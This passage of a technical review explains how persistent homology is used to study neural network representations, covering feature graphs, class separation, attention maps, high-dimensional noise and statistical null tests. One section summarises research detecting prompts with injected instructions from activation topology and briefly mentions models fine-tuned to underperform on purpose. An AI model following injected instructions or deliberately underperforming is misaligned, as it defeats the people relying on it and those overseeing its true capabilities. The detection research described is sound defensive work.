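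The calculation would not be difficult for small graphs. The graph of 302 stable edges on 227 features has at least 80 independent cycles (edges minus vertices plus components). Many may be triangles, which the clique complex would fill, and Ripser could count the remaining loops almost instantly. Deng and colleagues' graphs would need a different construction first, because their edges run only between neighbouring layers. Three features can therefore never all be joined, so the clique complex has no triangles and never fills a loop.

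A more serious difficulty is that the autoencoder itself can create loops. Suppose feature C is often active with A and with B, but A and B are rarely active together, so the graph is the path A–C–B. Larger autoencoders often split one feature into several more specific ones. If C splits into C₁ and C₂, which respond to different contexts, these two may rarely be active together, while A and B are still often active with both. The edges now form the square A–C₁–B–C₂, so a loop has appeared although the language model has not changed. In a graph of decoder similarity, C₁ and C₂ could share an edge from the start if their directions are similar, and two triangles would then fill the square. A loop of features would therefore be more convincing if it also appeared with autoencoders of other sizes and with more than one definition of an edge.

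## Complexes whose vertices are inputs or tokens

When the vertices are inputs, such as images or prompts, a hole is a feature of how they are arranged in one layer. Every layer responds to the same inputs, so researchers can compare the arrangement across layers, stages of training, or kinds of input. In language models the vertices can also be the tokens of a single text.

### Do layers simplify the shape of a class?

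Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that classifiers work by simplifying topology. They treated the inputs of one class as samples from a shape and estimated the shape's Betti numbers at every layer. In more than 10,000 experiments with networks that classified almost perfectly, the Betti numbers of each class nearly always fell to those of a solid ball, which has one component and no holes.

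In one experiment, a network with three neurons per layer learned to distinguish five discs from the rest of the square containing them. The network folded the square until the discs lay together, so the number of components they formed went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 from the second layer to the eighth.

The ReLU activation function, φ(z) = max(0, z), makes folding possible. It turns every negative number into zero, so different inputs can end up at the same point. The hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that was once the usual choice, gives different numbers different outputs. Applying it to each neuron bends and stretches the data without changing its topology. Naitzat and colleagues found that Betti numbers fell faster with ReLU, and they suggest this as a reason for its success. They also found that shallow networks changed the Betti numbers mainly in their last layers, while deep networks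 spread the change more evenly.

The Betti numbers also fell in the hyperbolic tangent networks, but more slowly. The weights can cause this if they flatten the data into fewer dimensions. Naitzat and colleagues point to rounding, since a computer stores values very close to 1 as exactly 1. But the estimated Betti numbers also depend on distances, which can change a lot while the topology stays the same.

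For example, multiplying the second neuron's activation by 0.1 squashes the clock ring into a thin ellipse. All twelve hours still occupy different points in the same order, and the next layer could undo the change. But opposite sides of the ring are now at most 0.2 apart, closer than most neighbouring hours. The H1 bar of length 1.21 disappears even though the curve is still closed, and only a few short bars remain, the longest of length 0.034.

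### Separating topology from distance

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) avoids using distances by identifying the inputs that the network sends to exactly the same point in a layer. Gluing those inputs together in the original data gives a space with the same topology as the layer's representation.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides. On each region it acts as a linear map plus a constant. It can therefore merge inputs in two ways: by flattening a region into fewer dimensions, or by sending two regions to places that overlap. Beshkov proves that the overlaps alone determine the homology if the part of the data in each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points:

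Hₖ(Φ(M)) ≅ Hₖ(M/O)

Here M is the shape from which the data come, Φ(M) is its image in the layer, and M/O is M with the overlapping inputs glued together. To find an overlap, the method uses linear programming to check whether, for a data point p in one region, another region contains a point x with Φ(x) = Φ(p).

In a first test, small networks learned to draw curves in the plane. The ends of one curve come close together without meeting. Persistent homology detects a loop in this curve, while the quotient method correctly detects none.

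Beshkov then repeated part of the earlier work on classifiers, using three artificial datasets of 7,500 to 8,000 points. The class under study consisted of nine discs, nine rings or nine hollow spheres, so its Betti numbers were (9, 0, 0), (9, 9, 0) or (9, 0, 9). The numbers again dropped quickly in the early layers when computed with persistent homology, but declined more slowly in all three datasets when computed with the quotient method. The early layers therefore seem to squeeze and bend a class long before the network merges its parts.

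Some of the slowness could come from the method, which checks only regions that contain data points because a large network has too many regions to list. When it misses an overlap, the calculated space stays closer to the original data, so change looks slower. The opposite error is also possible, because the point x that matches p may lie outside the shape the data come from. The method also requires knowing that shape, and for now it takes too much computation to use on large networks.

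It is unclear how much a classifier needs to change the topology of its data. If a flat boundary separates two classes in the final layer, the classifier can tell them apart whether each class forms a ball or a ring. But trained classifiers often draw all the members of a class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Beshkov notes that this simplifies the topology more than the task requires.

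### Where the classes come apart

The number of components also leaves out which inputs each component contains. *HOLE* keeps track of this to show where in a network the classes separate. It uses H0 alone, and its default dissimilarity is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. At each threshold it compares the clusters with the true classes:

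purity = (1/N) × the sum, over clusters, of the size of the largest class in the cluster

homogeneity = (1/N) × the sum, over classes, of the largest number of members in one cluster

*HOLE* picks the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Purity is low when clusters mix classes, and homogeneity is low when classes are scattered over many clusters. With 200 images in ten equal classes, making every image its own cluster gives a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.05, while putting all the images in one cluster gives a purity of 0.1 and a homogeneity of 1.

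The main test used 200 images from CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer classified 96.0% of test images correctly. In the early and middle layers, homogeneity stayed near 0.05, and the 200 images formed about 199 clusters. Homogeneity then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, where 33 clusters remained. Excluding the smallest clusters left nine or ten in layer 11, close to the dataset's ten classes.

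Earlier layers may still contain information about the classes despite their low values. A linear probe might separate the classes in a layer where *HOLE* finds no clusters. The weights in the score favour purity, so leaving every image in its own cluster scores 0.715, while putting them all in one cluster scores only 0.37. H0 also merges two clusters as soon as one pair of points is close enough, so a single ambiguous image can join two classes. The values jump in layer 10 because the gaps between classes become wider than the gaps within them.

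Homogeneity can also reveal damage that barely affects accuracy. Storing the network's weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory, reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 94.0%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11. *HOLE* leaves out loops because a loop would describe the shape of a single class, not its separation from the others.

### Following a hole from layer to layer

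Two layers may each have one loop without its being the same loop. An ordinary filtration can't settle this, because neither layer's complex contains the other's. Zigzag persistence places the part they share between them:

K₁ ⊇ K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂ ∩ K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

Here K₁ is the first layer's complex, K₂ is the second's, and so on. A loop in K₁ continues into K₂ if some cycle representing it lies in both complexes and still surrounds a hole in K₂. Each bar therefore spans a range of layers instead of a range of distances.

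Suppose one layer arranges the twelve hours in their usual order around a ring, and the next layer arranges them in steps of five: 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. If each hour has edges to its two nearest neighbours, both layers have Betti numbers (1, 1). But the two rings have no edges in common, so the shared part is twelve separate points, where the first loop ends and another begins. If the second layer had kept the usual order, the loop would have one bar covering both layers, even if the ring had doubled in size.

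Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied this method to Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia 6.9B. Each vertex is a prompt, represented by the activation vector of its last token, which can depend on the whole prompt. In each layer, they join every prompt to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and build the clique complex. Because the number of neighbours is fixed, stretching all the activations uniformly doesn't change the complex, whereas it can change one built with a fixed distance threshold.

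For any two layers, they calculate the share of holes in the first that last all the way to the second. They describe four phases, beginning with the first layers, where the prompts change neighbours rapidly. In the middle layers, many relations between prompts survive for a long time. A transitional phase then refines these relations, and in the last layers the prompts rearrange again as the model prepares its output. The pattern was similar across models, datasets and numbers of neighbours, although the values differed.

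Gardinazzi and colleagues also used the method to choose layers to remove from a model. The smaller models performed about as well as those produced by existing methods, which compare representations in different layers directly. This supports the idea that some layers change little, but it is not evidence that tracking holes works better than a simple similarity score. Removing a layer also changes much more than the holes in its representations.

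### Comparing two kinds of prompt

Point clouds can also show how a model responds to different kinds of input. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary prompts with prompts whose accompanying documents contain injected instructions, using six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point is again the activation vector of a prompt's last token.

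For each layer studied, they drew 64 samples of ordinary prompts and 64 samples of prompts with injected instructions, with 4,096 prompts in each sample. They computed the H0 and H1 barcodes of every sample and reduced each to 41 statistics, including the number of bars, the persistent entropy, and the averages and spreads of births, deaths and lengths. In the samples with injected instructions, H0 bars ended later on average, and there were fewer loops, which lasted longer.

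The later H0 deaths occurred in all six models, but the other two changes had exceptions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others. In layer 32, the smallest model had more loops instead of fewer, and Mixtral's loops were shorter instead of longer. Fay and colleagues report a similar pattern for two models fine-tuned to underperform on purpose.

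Fay and colleagues call the pattern "topological compression" because the cloud has fewer distinct features, even though its points are further apart. The mean H0 death separates the two kinds of prompt better than any other statistic. H0 deaths are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, so their mean measures the spacing between neighbouring points. Fay and colleagues caution that it also stands in for other statistics they dropped for being strongly correlated with it, and that H0 and H1 statistics are closely related in their data. Its ranking therefore does not prove that loops are uninformative.

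A change of scale could explain part of the pattern. If injected instructions only scaled the cloud up by 10%, every H0 death would come 10% later and every loop would last 10% longer, but the number of loops would stay the same. The drop in the number of loops therefore needs another explanation, though it is also the least consistent of the three changes. Rescaling every cloud to the same average distance before computing the barcodes would show how much of the pattern comes from size.

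A simpler measure also differs between the two kinds of prompt. Fay and colleagues take the nearest neighbours of each point, apply PCA, and compare the variance along the first direction with the rest:

local dispersion ratio = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

The variances are numbered from largest to smallest, starting with λ₁. In the middle layers, the ratio was higher than for ordinary prompts when the model carried out or ignored the injected instructions. It was lower when the model refused the prompt. This difference in local spread can be found without computing homology, and it relates to the model's behaviour more directly than the barcodes do.

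### Judging sets and judging single prompts

A logistic regression on the barcode statistics separated the two kinds of sample perfectly in all six models. Fay and colleagues set their results for Mistral beside those of linear classifiers trained on 1,000 activation vectors of each kind:

| Layer | Barcode statistics | Linear discriminant analysis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.870 |
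| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These accuracies are not comparable, because the barcode classifier labels a set of 4,096 prompts that are all of one kind, while the linear method classifies one prompt at a time. Labeling a set is far easier. If the mean of some quantity differs between the two kinds of prompt by a tenth of its standard deviation, a classifier using that quantity is right 52% of the time on single prompts, but 99.9% of the time on averages over 4,096 prompts. A fairer test would give the linear methods the average activation vector of each set.

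The samples also overlap. Together they contain 524,288 activation vectors per layer, but the dataset has a little over 62,000 examples, so each example appears in about eight samples on average. The training and test samples therefore share many prompts. Perfect accuracy on these samples shows that the two collections of prompts have different barcodes, but not that the classifier would work on new collections.

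Fay and colleagues also analyzed prompts one at a time, plotting each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers. Most points lie near the diagonal, because each layer of these models adds only a modest change to a shared activation vector. Neurons that change more can form loops away from the diagonal. In Mistral's early layers, ordinary prompts gave more total H1 persistence than prompts with injected instructions, but this relation changed from about layer 12. The difference vanished when the researchers shuffled the neurons, which shows that it depends on matching each neuron with itself in the next layer. The difference also largely disappeared when they compared layers that were ten apart.

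### Changes during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* uses the same 41 statistics to follow four models of one to seven billion parameters through fine-tuning, a short period of further training on chosen examples. Each model was fine-tuned separately on helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of the two, giving twelve combinations of model and training data.

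The study measures activations on 750 fixed prompts, divided into three sets of 250. Each point cloud contains one set, and the barcodes are computed from overlapping subsamples of 160 prompts. The study measures change by the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of consecutive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. This distance rose quickly and then fell. It peaked at about step 20 in Gemma, one of the smaller models, and at steps 5 to 10 in the two largest.

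To test whether change is concentrated early, the study calculates the share that falls in the first third of training:

C = (sum of the distances in the first third) / (sum of all the distances)

It then shuffles the order of the checkpoints thousands of times and recalculates C each time. The true order gave a significantly higher C in 11 of the 12 combinations, all except Gemma trained on helpful answers. Repeating the early steps with other random seeds in three of the models gave nearly the same curves.

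The shuffling test establishes the timing, but any quantity that changes quickly and then settles would pass it. The geometric controls are a better test of whether homology adds anything. The study tracked how far the centre of each cloud moved and how its total variance and average pairwise distance changed. All three had the same early peak, but in Gemma they returned to their baseline by about step 35, while the H1 distance stayed higher for longer.

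This could mean that the prompts continue to rearrange after the cloud as a whole has settled. It could also come from many short bars that each shift a little at every step, since the Wasserstein distance adds up small differences. A random Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions has about 238 loops, so there are probably many short bars. Comparing two subsamples from the same checkpoint would show how large the distance is when the model hasn't changed.

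The Gaussian cloud also had an H0 entropy of about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. With 160 points there are 159 finite H0 bars, so the entropy can be at most ln 159, which is also about 5.07. An entropy this high means only that the bars have nearly equal lengths. The study therefore relies on how all the statistics change together rather than on any single value.

The early burst did not depend on what the model was learning. With three runs for each training set, the differences between helpful, harmless and mixed training were no larger than those between random groupings of the runs (p-values of 0.92 to 0.998). Larger differences appeared by the end of training, mostly in H1 statistics, but they come from a single run for each training set, which is too few for a permutation test, according to the study.

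The link to behaviour was weak. Three of the models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and they refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout, although their barcodes changed. The fourth, Phi-3, had received such training, and its refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training set. The study concludes that topology reveals changes that refusal rates miss, but the results would be the same if the barcodes responded to changes that have little to do with refusal.

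The models' next-token probabilities are a more sensitive measure of behaviour. In four of nine runs, they changed fastest at the same checkpoint where the change in H1 peaked, and in the other five, one checkpoint later. Because the checkpoints are five steps apart, this is only slight evidence that representations change before behaviour.

### Tokens joined by attention

The vertices can also be the tokens of one text, with edges that come from the model's own calculations. Most language models are transformers, which update each token's activation vector by mixing in information from other tokens. An attention head sets the proportions of the mixture in a table whose row i lists the weight that token i gives to every token. Each row sums to 1. The early model BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 such tables for each text.

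In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) turned each attention map into a graph whose vertices are tokens. Two tokens share an edge at threshold t if either gives the other an attention weight of at least t. Lowering t adds edges, so the dissimilarity between two tokens is one minus the larger of the two weights.

The basic filtration of Kushnareva and colleagues has edges but no triangles, as in the connectomes of Songdechakraiwut and Wu. Loops therefore never die, and the H1 barcode only lists the weights of the edges outside the spanning tree. For their barcode statistics, they used Ripser++, a version of Ripser that builds the clique complex, so loops can die.

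They used these graphs, obtained by running BERT on each text, to tell human writing from text by GPT-2. A linear classifier on all their features reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for BERT fully trained on the task and 68.1% for a method based on word counts. The sum of the H0 bar lengths alone reached 82%. This sum was usually lower for human text, meaning more of the attention weight lay on the strongest tree connecting the tokens. Leaving out the loop features, which are slow to compute, reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to come from connectivity.

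The features captured sentence length and the depth of grammatical structure better than meaning, as one would expect from graphs without words on their vertices. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, therefore tested them on a grammar task, deciding whether an English sentence is acceptable. They measured performance by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. On sentences from sources not used in training, the features raised the score of a fine-tuned BERT from 0.536 to 0.565. The average H0 bar length alone raised it to 0.542.

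The H0 barcode does not distinguish a chain of edges from a star with the same weights. The examples include a head where each token attends to the next, which forms a chain, and another where every token attends to the end-of-sentence marker, which forms a star.

Neither of these papers shows how well a simpler summary of the same attention weights would do. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026) makes that comparison on the English grammar task with two classifiers. For every head, one received ten statistics of the H0 bars, and the other received four simple quantities: how evenly each token spreads its attention, how much it gives to itself, its largest weight, and how much the weights differ between the two directions.

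| Method | Familiar sources (521 sentences) | New sources (497 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| H0 statistics | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT's own classifier | 0.599 | 0.545 |

The simple statistics scored higher on both sets with fewer than half as many features. Their advantage on new sources was 0.070, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.140, so it could be due to chance. These results are no reason to prefer H0, but loops or the larger set of features in the 2022 work could still help.

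AlMarri also points out that a text with n tokens has n − 1 finite H0 bars, so dividing the total length of the bars by their average length and adding 1 gives the number of tokens. A classifier that appears to use the shape of attention could therefore be using sentence length. In this case, however, a linear classifier could not predict acceptability from sentence length alone.

The barcode also doesn't record the direction of attention, because AlMarri averages the two weights between each pair of tokens. If three tokens each divide their attention equally among all three, every weight is 1/3 and both finite H0 bars end at 2/3. The barcode is the same if the first token attends mostly to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, with weights of 0.6 in that direction, 1/15 in the other and 1/3 for the token itself, because each pair still averages 1/3. Taking the larger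 weight, as the two earlier papers do, makes the bars end at 0.4 in the second case, but the barcode still doesn't change if all three tokens reverse direction.

*HalluZig* (2026) tracks attention graphs through the layers to detect hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. It averages the heads in each layer, keeps only the strongest edges, and applies zigzag persistence to the resulting sequence of graphs. Averaging makes the calculation smaller, but it mixes heads with different roles. If one head forms a chain and another a star, their average can contain loops that neither head has.

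## Noise, chance and simpler geometric explanations

A layer's activations can contain a loop that does not appear in the barcode, because small noise in each coordinate can add up to large changes in distance when there are many coordinates. Activation vectors often have thousands of coordinates.

### Why high dimension hides loops

Suppose independent noise with standard deviation s shifts each of a point's d coordinates. If two points both receive such noise, their difference in any one coordinate gains a variance of 2s². Adding this up over all the coordinates gives

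expected squared distance = (distance without noise)² + 2ds²

For points on a circle of radius 1 with s = 0.25, taking square roots gives these typical distances:

| Position on the circle | No noise | 2 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| A third of the way round | 1.73 | 1.80 | 3.04 |
| Opposite points | 2 | 2.06 | 3.20 |

Opposite points are about four times as far apart as close neighbours in two dimensions, but only 1.28 times as far apart in 50 dimensions. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) proves that, whatever the original shape, noise comes to account for almost all of every distance as the number of dimensions grows.

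The bar of a densely sampled circle starts when close neighbours join and ends when points a third of the way round join. At the typical distances in 50 dimensions, it would run from 2.50 to 3.04. This bar is short, but it would still be the only one, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves their order unchanged. But actual distances vary around the typical values with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.3. About 3.5% of the time, a pair of close neighbours ends up further apart than a pair of opposite points, so some edges across the circle enter before some edges along it. Replacing the distances with their ranks does not help, because the noise changes the ranks too.

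The stability theorem still holds, but its bound is too loose to protect the loop here. The persistence diagram can move by no more than the largest change in any distance, which is at least 2.5 in this example, so the theorem guarantees only that bars longer than 5 survive. The circle's bar has length 1.73, and a shift of only 0.87 would move it to the diagonal, so the loop can vanish without violating the theorem.

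A network usually gives the same activation vector each time it receives the same input, so there may be no measurement noise. Instead, everything that varies between inputs other than the feature being studied acts as noise. In a search for a ring of weekdays, for example, this includes the topic and length of each sentence. Such variation is rarely equal in all directions, but if it is independent of the weekday, the formula still works with 2ds² replaced by twice the total variance.

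### Distances from a neighbour graph

Damrich and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from a circle in 50 dimensions. They scored each barcode by the gap between its longest H1 bar, of length p₁, and its second longest, of length p₂:

score = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

The score was zero unless a loop lasted until at least 1.25 times the distance at which it appeared. With ordinary distances, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. At a noise level of 0.25, the loop was already lost at about 30 dimensions.

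In two dimensions, noise hides the loop by moving some points into the middle of the circle, which fills it early. The middle stays empty in 50 dimensions, but all distances become too similar for the loop to be detected. Methods designed to handle stray points therefore did little to help there. One of them, the distance-to-measure, takes account of how far each point is from its neighbours, and it stopped detecting the circle at a lower noise level than ordinary distances did.

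The remedy is to join each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure distance on the resulting graph. A point's nearest neighbours still carry information about the shape even when their distances barely differ from the rest. The shortest path along the graph is a poor choice, because one wrong edge across the circle creates a shortcut for many pairs. Damrich and colleagues instead use spectral distances, which depend on random walks and so take account of every edge. One of these is the effective resistance:

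resistance between i and j = (Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ) / (sum of all vertices' edge counts)

Here Hᵢⱼ is the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from i to j. On the twelve-hour clock, with edges between neighbouring hours, the average is 11 steps to the next hour and 36 to the opposite one. In large graphs the formula depends almost entirely on how many edges i and j have, so Damrich and colleagues use a version that corrects for this. They also use the diffusion distance, which compares where walkers from two starting points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

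Effective resistance and diffusion distance both detected the circle at noise levels where ordinary distances failed. They also did better on most of the other artificial shapes, but on a sparsely sampled torus effective resistance only matched ordinary distances and diffusion distance did poorly. In a check for false positives, no method found a persistent loop on a sphere, which has none.

The real data were six datasets of gene activity in single cells, with 10 to 5,156 dimensions after processing. Biologists knew that each dataset contained one or more cycles, such as cell division. The malaria data should have two, one for the parasite's replication in red blood cells and one for its transmission between humans and mosquitoes. Persistent homology failed to identify both with correlation distance, but found them with scores above 0.9 using two spectral distances, effective resistance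 and diffusion distance. Spectral distances also scored higher overall than the alternatives across the six datasets.

These scores use the best settings for each method and dataset, and choosing them this way requires knowing the answer. Damrich and colleagues suggest applying the method to neural networks but do not test it on them. Spectral distances also fail when there are enough dimensions, although they tolerate more than ten times as many as ordinary distances.

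### When principal components help

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) studied a fixed number of points as the number of dimensions, d, grows without limit. The original points vary in only a few coordinates, but noise of variance ν enters all d. Every distance between points then equals √(2νd) plus a bounded error, so the points come to resemble the corners of a regular simplex, which are all equally far apart. In an exact regular simplex, every edge enters at once and no loop can form. In the noisy data, loops appear and fill at ever larger distances, but the lengths of their bars stay bounded, so each length becomes a negligible fraction of the distance at which the bar ends.

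The Čech complex is affected more by noise. Three equally spaced points leave a small gap between their balls, and the gap lasts longer as the dimension d grows because the noise pushes the points further apart. For a regular simplex of this size, the loops persist over a range of radii of about 0.11√(νd). This is about 11 when ν = 1 and d = 10,000, and none of it comes from the original shape.

Hiraoka and colleagues then apply normalised PCA, which keeps a few principal components and rescales them to equal variance. If the noise is Gaussian and the researcher keeps exactly as many components as the original data have dimensions, the bars of the Vietoris–Rips complex stay within a bounded distance of the original ones. This is an improvement, but the error can still be large. Their proof also shows that the barcode of the compressed data approaches that of compressed noise, because PCA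 eventually selects directions in the noise when there are too few points for the number of dimensions.

PCA works much better when there are many points. A circle of radius 1 adds a variance of 0.5 in each of its two directions, while noise with s = 0.25 adds 0.0625 in every direction. With 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, PCA should find the circle's plane easily. Projecting onto it leaves two coordinates of noise and returns the typical distances to about 0.5 and 2.1. Standard results on random covariance matrices imply that PCA fails completely to find this plane only when there are more than about 64 dimensions per point.

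The number of principal components kept also matters. In tests by Damrich and colleagues, keeping too many left noise in the data, and keeping too few removed part of the shape. Rescaling the components gave no consistent benefit. Even with a well-chosen number of components, PCA did only about as well as effective resistance on the circle, and worse on two linked circles and on a circle pinched almost into a figure eight.

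PCA can also discard a real loop if other properties of the inputs account for more of the variance. If the loop represents weekdays, for example, the leading components may describe topic and sentence length instead. Using sentences that differ only in the weekday would remove much of this variation.

### Comparing a bar with chance

A long bar is evidence of structure only if data without that structure rarely produce one as long. How often they do depends on which properties of the original data the comparison data preserve.

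| Comparison | What a clear difference rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension | A round, featureless cloud | Clusters, or more variance in some directions than others |
| Each coordinate shuffled separately | Unrelated coordinates with the same individual distributions | Ordinary correlation between coordinates |
| Shuffled group labels | Two groups of barcodes from the same distribution | Whether the groups differ in holes, spacing or size |
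| Random clique complex | Weights with no relation to one another | Any geometry, and signals shared by many vertices |
| Confidence set | An accident of which points were sampled | Whether the shape has a simple explanation |
| Universal null distribution | A typical noise bar, if the conjecture behind the test holds | What produced the loop, and whether it matters |

The fine-tuning study showed that even a Gaussian cloud contains many loops, so a high loop count alone is not evidence of structure. Activations also usually vary more in some directions than in others, and this alone can make them differ from a round cloud. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations is a stricter comparison because it preserves these unequal variances and the correlations between coordinates.

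The permutation test in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) can compare two groups of networks or prompts. It measures how alike the barcodes are within each group, then reassigns them to groups at random and measures again. With three barcodes in each group, there are only ten distinct ways to divide them, so the p-value can't be below 0.1. Generating more barcodes from overlapping subsamples does not solve this. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* found that treating such subsamples as independent greatly exaggerated the significance of its results.

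Random clique complexes are a suitable baseline for graphs of neurons or features. A researcher repeatedly assigns random weights to the edges and records the range of the resulting Betti curves. Curto and colleagues compare the areas under the curves, as the hippocampus study did. Real data often have fewer holes than random weights produce, but this isn't evidence for any particular loop. The area under a Betti curve also doesn't directly measure geometry. In simulations by Giusti and colleagues, the curves for random points rose as the dimension of the space increased from 5 to 88.

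The relative heights of the curves can also mislead. Chung, Dias and Sederberg, in *Topological Features of Random Networks in High Dimensions*, simulated networks driven by a small number of inputs. In small networks β₁ was higher than β₂ and β₃, the same order that geometric data gave in the hippocampus study. In larger networks the order reversed, although the activity was generated in the same way. When the neurons' responses were nonlinear, the order reversed at smaller sizes. A comparison therefore needs the same number of neurons and, ideally, a similar activation function.

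Two reasonable nulls can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examined how models trained on biological data arrange genes. Loops exceeded one null distribution in 11 of 12 layers, and the study suggests that the genes lie along cyclic structures. But none of 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant, which the study attributes to the topology being closely tied to the graph's connectivity. The loops are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but simpler graph properties that rewiring preserves may be enough to explain them.

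A confidence set estimates how far the diagram could be from that of the underlying shape. If this distance is at most ε with 95% confidence, any bar longer than 2ε counts as real. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, consider such sets coarse because they use one margin for the whole diagram. They also consider the assumptions about the underlying shape restrictive.

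Bobrowski and Skraba propose a test for individual bars instead. They use the ratio of death to birth, r = d/b, because it does not change when the whole cloud expands. Their experiments suggest that, after a simple transformation, the ratios of noise bars follow the same distribution for almost any random point cloud. This is a conjecture, but it held for samples from many surfaces, for random walks, and for real images and sound recordings. For Vietoris–Rips complexes, the p-value of a bar simplifies to

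p = exp(−0.56 × ln r / G)

where G is the geometric mean of ln r over all the bars in that dimension. Suppose a barcode has 1,000 H1 bars with G = 0.05, so that loops typically fill at about 1.05 times the distance at which they appear. To keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%, a bar needs a p-value below 0.00005. This requires r to be at least 2.4.

The test can reject loops that look convincing. Bobrowski and Skraba sampled 1,000 points from a ring of outer radius 1 with a strip cut out of it. This shape has no hole, but points on either side of the cut join as the scale grows, which produces a long bar. The test reliably rejected this bar once the cut was about 0.15 wide. It often accepted the loop when the cut was very narrow, because 1,000 points are too few to reveal the gap.

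The test may be less reliable on activations. It needs many noise bars to estimate G, and the main experiments used between 10,000 and a million points in a few dimensions. Both exceptions that Bobrowski and Skraba found were point clouds with unusually even spacing, and high-dimensional noise also makes distances more even. The conjecture concerns points in Euclidean space, so it does not automatically cover correlations between neurons. *Beyond Signal and Noise* (2023) nevertheless applies the test to networks from neuroscience and finance.

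### One shared signal can remove the holes

Suppose every neuron in a layer follows one common signal, such as the brightness of the image, with a different strength and its own independent noise. The correlation between two neurons is then the product of their strengths. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for neurons A, B, C and D, the correlations are:

| AB | AC | BC | AD | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
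| 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The edges enter in this order, and no unfilled loop ever appears. A is the strongest neuron, so whenever two other neurons share an edge, both already have an edge to A. Triangles that meet at A therefore fill every loop.

A matrix has rank one if its entries are products xᵢxⱼ. In *Betti Curves of Rank One Symmetric Matrices*, Curto, Paik and Rivin (2021) prove that when all the xᵢ have the same sign, β₁ and all higher Betti numbers are zero at every threshold, for any number of neurons. This holds whether the edges enter from the largest product to the smallest or in reverse.

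With mixed signs, the direction matters. If the largest products enter first, there are still no holes. If the most negative products enter first, the early edges run only between neurons of opposite sign. With k neurons of one sign and m of the other, the number of loops then climbs to

β₁ = (k − 1)(m − 1)

before the remaining edges fill them. For 50 neurons of each sign this is 2,401 loops, all produced by one signal. The usual rules, which start with the highest signed or absolute correlations, avoid this.

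The theorem also applies to some point clouds. If activation vectors are perpendicular to one another and have different lengths, the distances between them have the same order as the entries of a rank-one matrix. The cloud then has no holes of any dimension, even though the vectors span as many dimensions as there are points, so a lack of holes does not show that a representation is low-dimensional.

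Curto, Paik and Rivin looked for the rank-one pattern in recordings from the brains of zebrafish larvae. Another laboratory had already identified cell assemblies, groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The Betti curves of two assemblies matched the rank-one pattern, although the matrix's singular values, the usual test of rank, suggested no such structure. Randomly chosen groups of the same size did not match it, even though each included the assembly's most active neuron, so that neuron alone could not have produced the pattern by filling every loop.

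Nonzero higher Betti numbers rule out a rank-one matrix with entries of one sign, but zeros do not prove rank one, because other matrices produce them too. This ambiguity also limits what Betti curves can reveal about geometry. *Integral Betti signature confirms the hyperbolic geometry* (2024) uses the curves to argue that brain, climate and financial networks have hyperbolic geometry, in which space branches out like a tree. Distances along a tree produce no loops, but neither does a single signal that moves every share price, so low curves alone cannot distinguish the two. Removing the strongest shared signal and recomputing the curves would help show whether anything else keeps them low.

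### Does topology identify layers better than geometry?

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, tested how much information about a representation survives when exact distances are replaced by neighbourhood relations. They ranked the distances between responses to every pair of images and applied two cutoffs, l and u. Distances ranked below l become 0, those above u become 1, and those in between rise steadily from 0 to 1. The result is almost a graph of which images are neighbours when l and u are close together, and it keeps most of the geometry when they are far apart.

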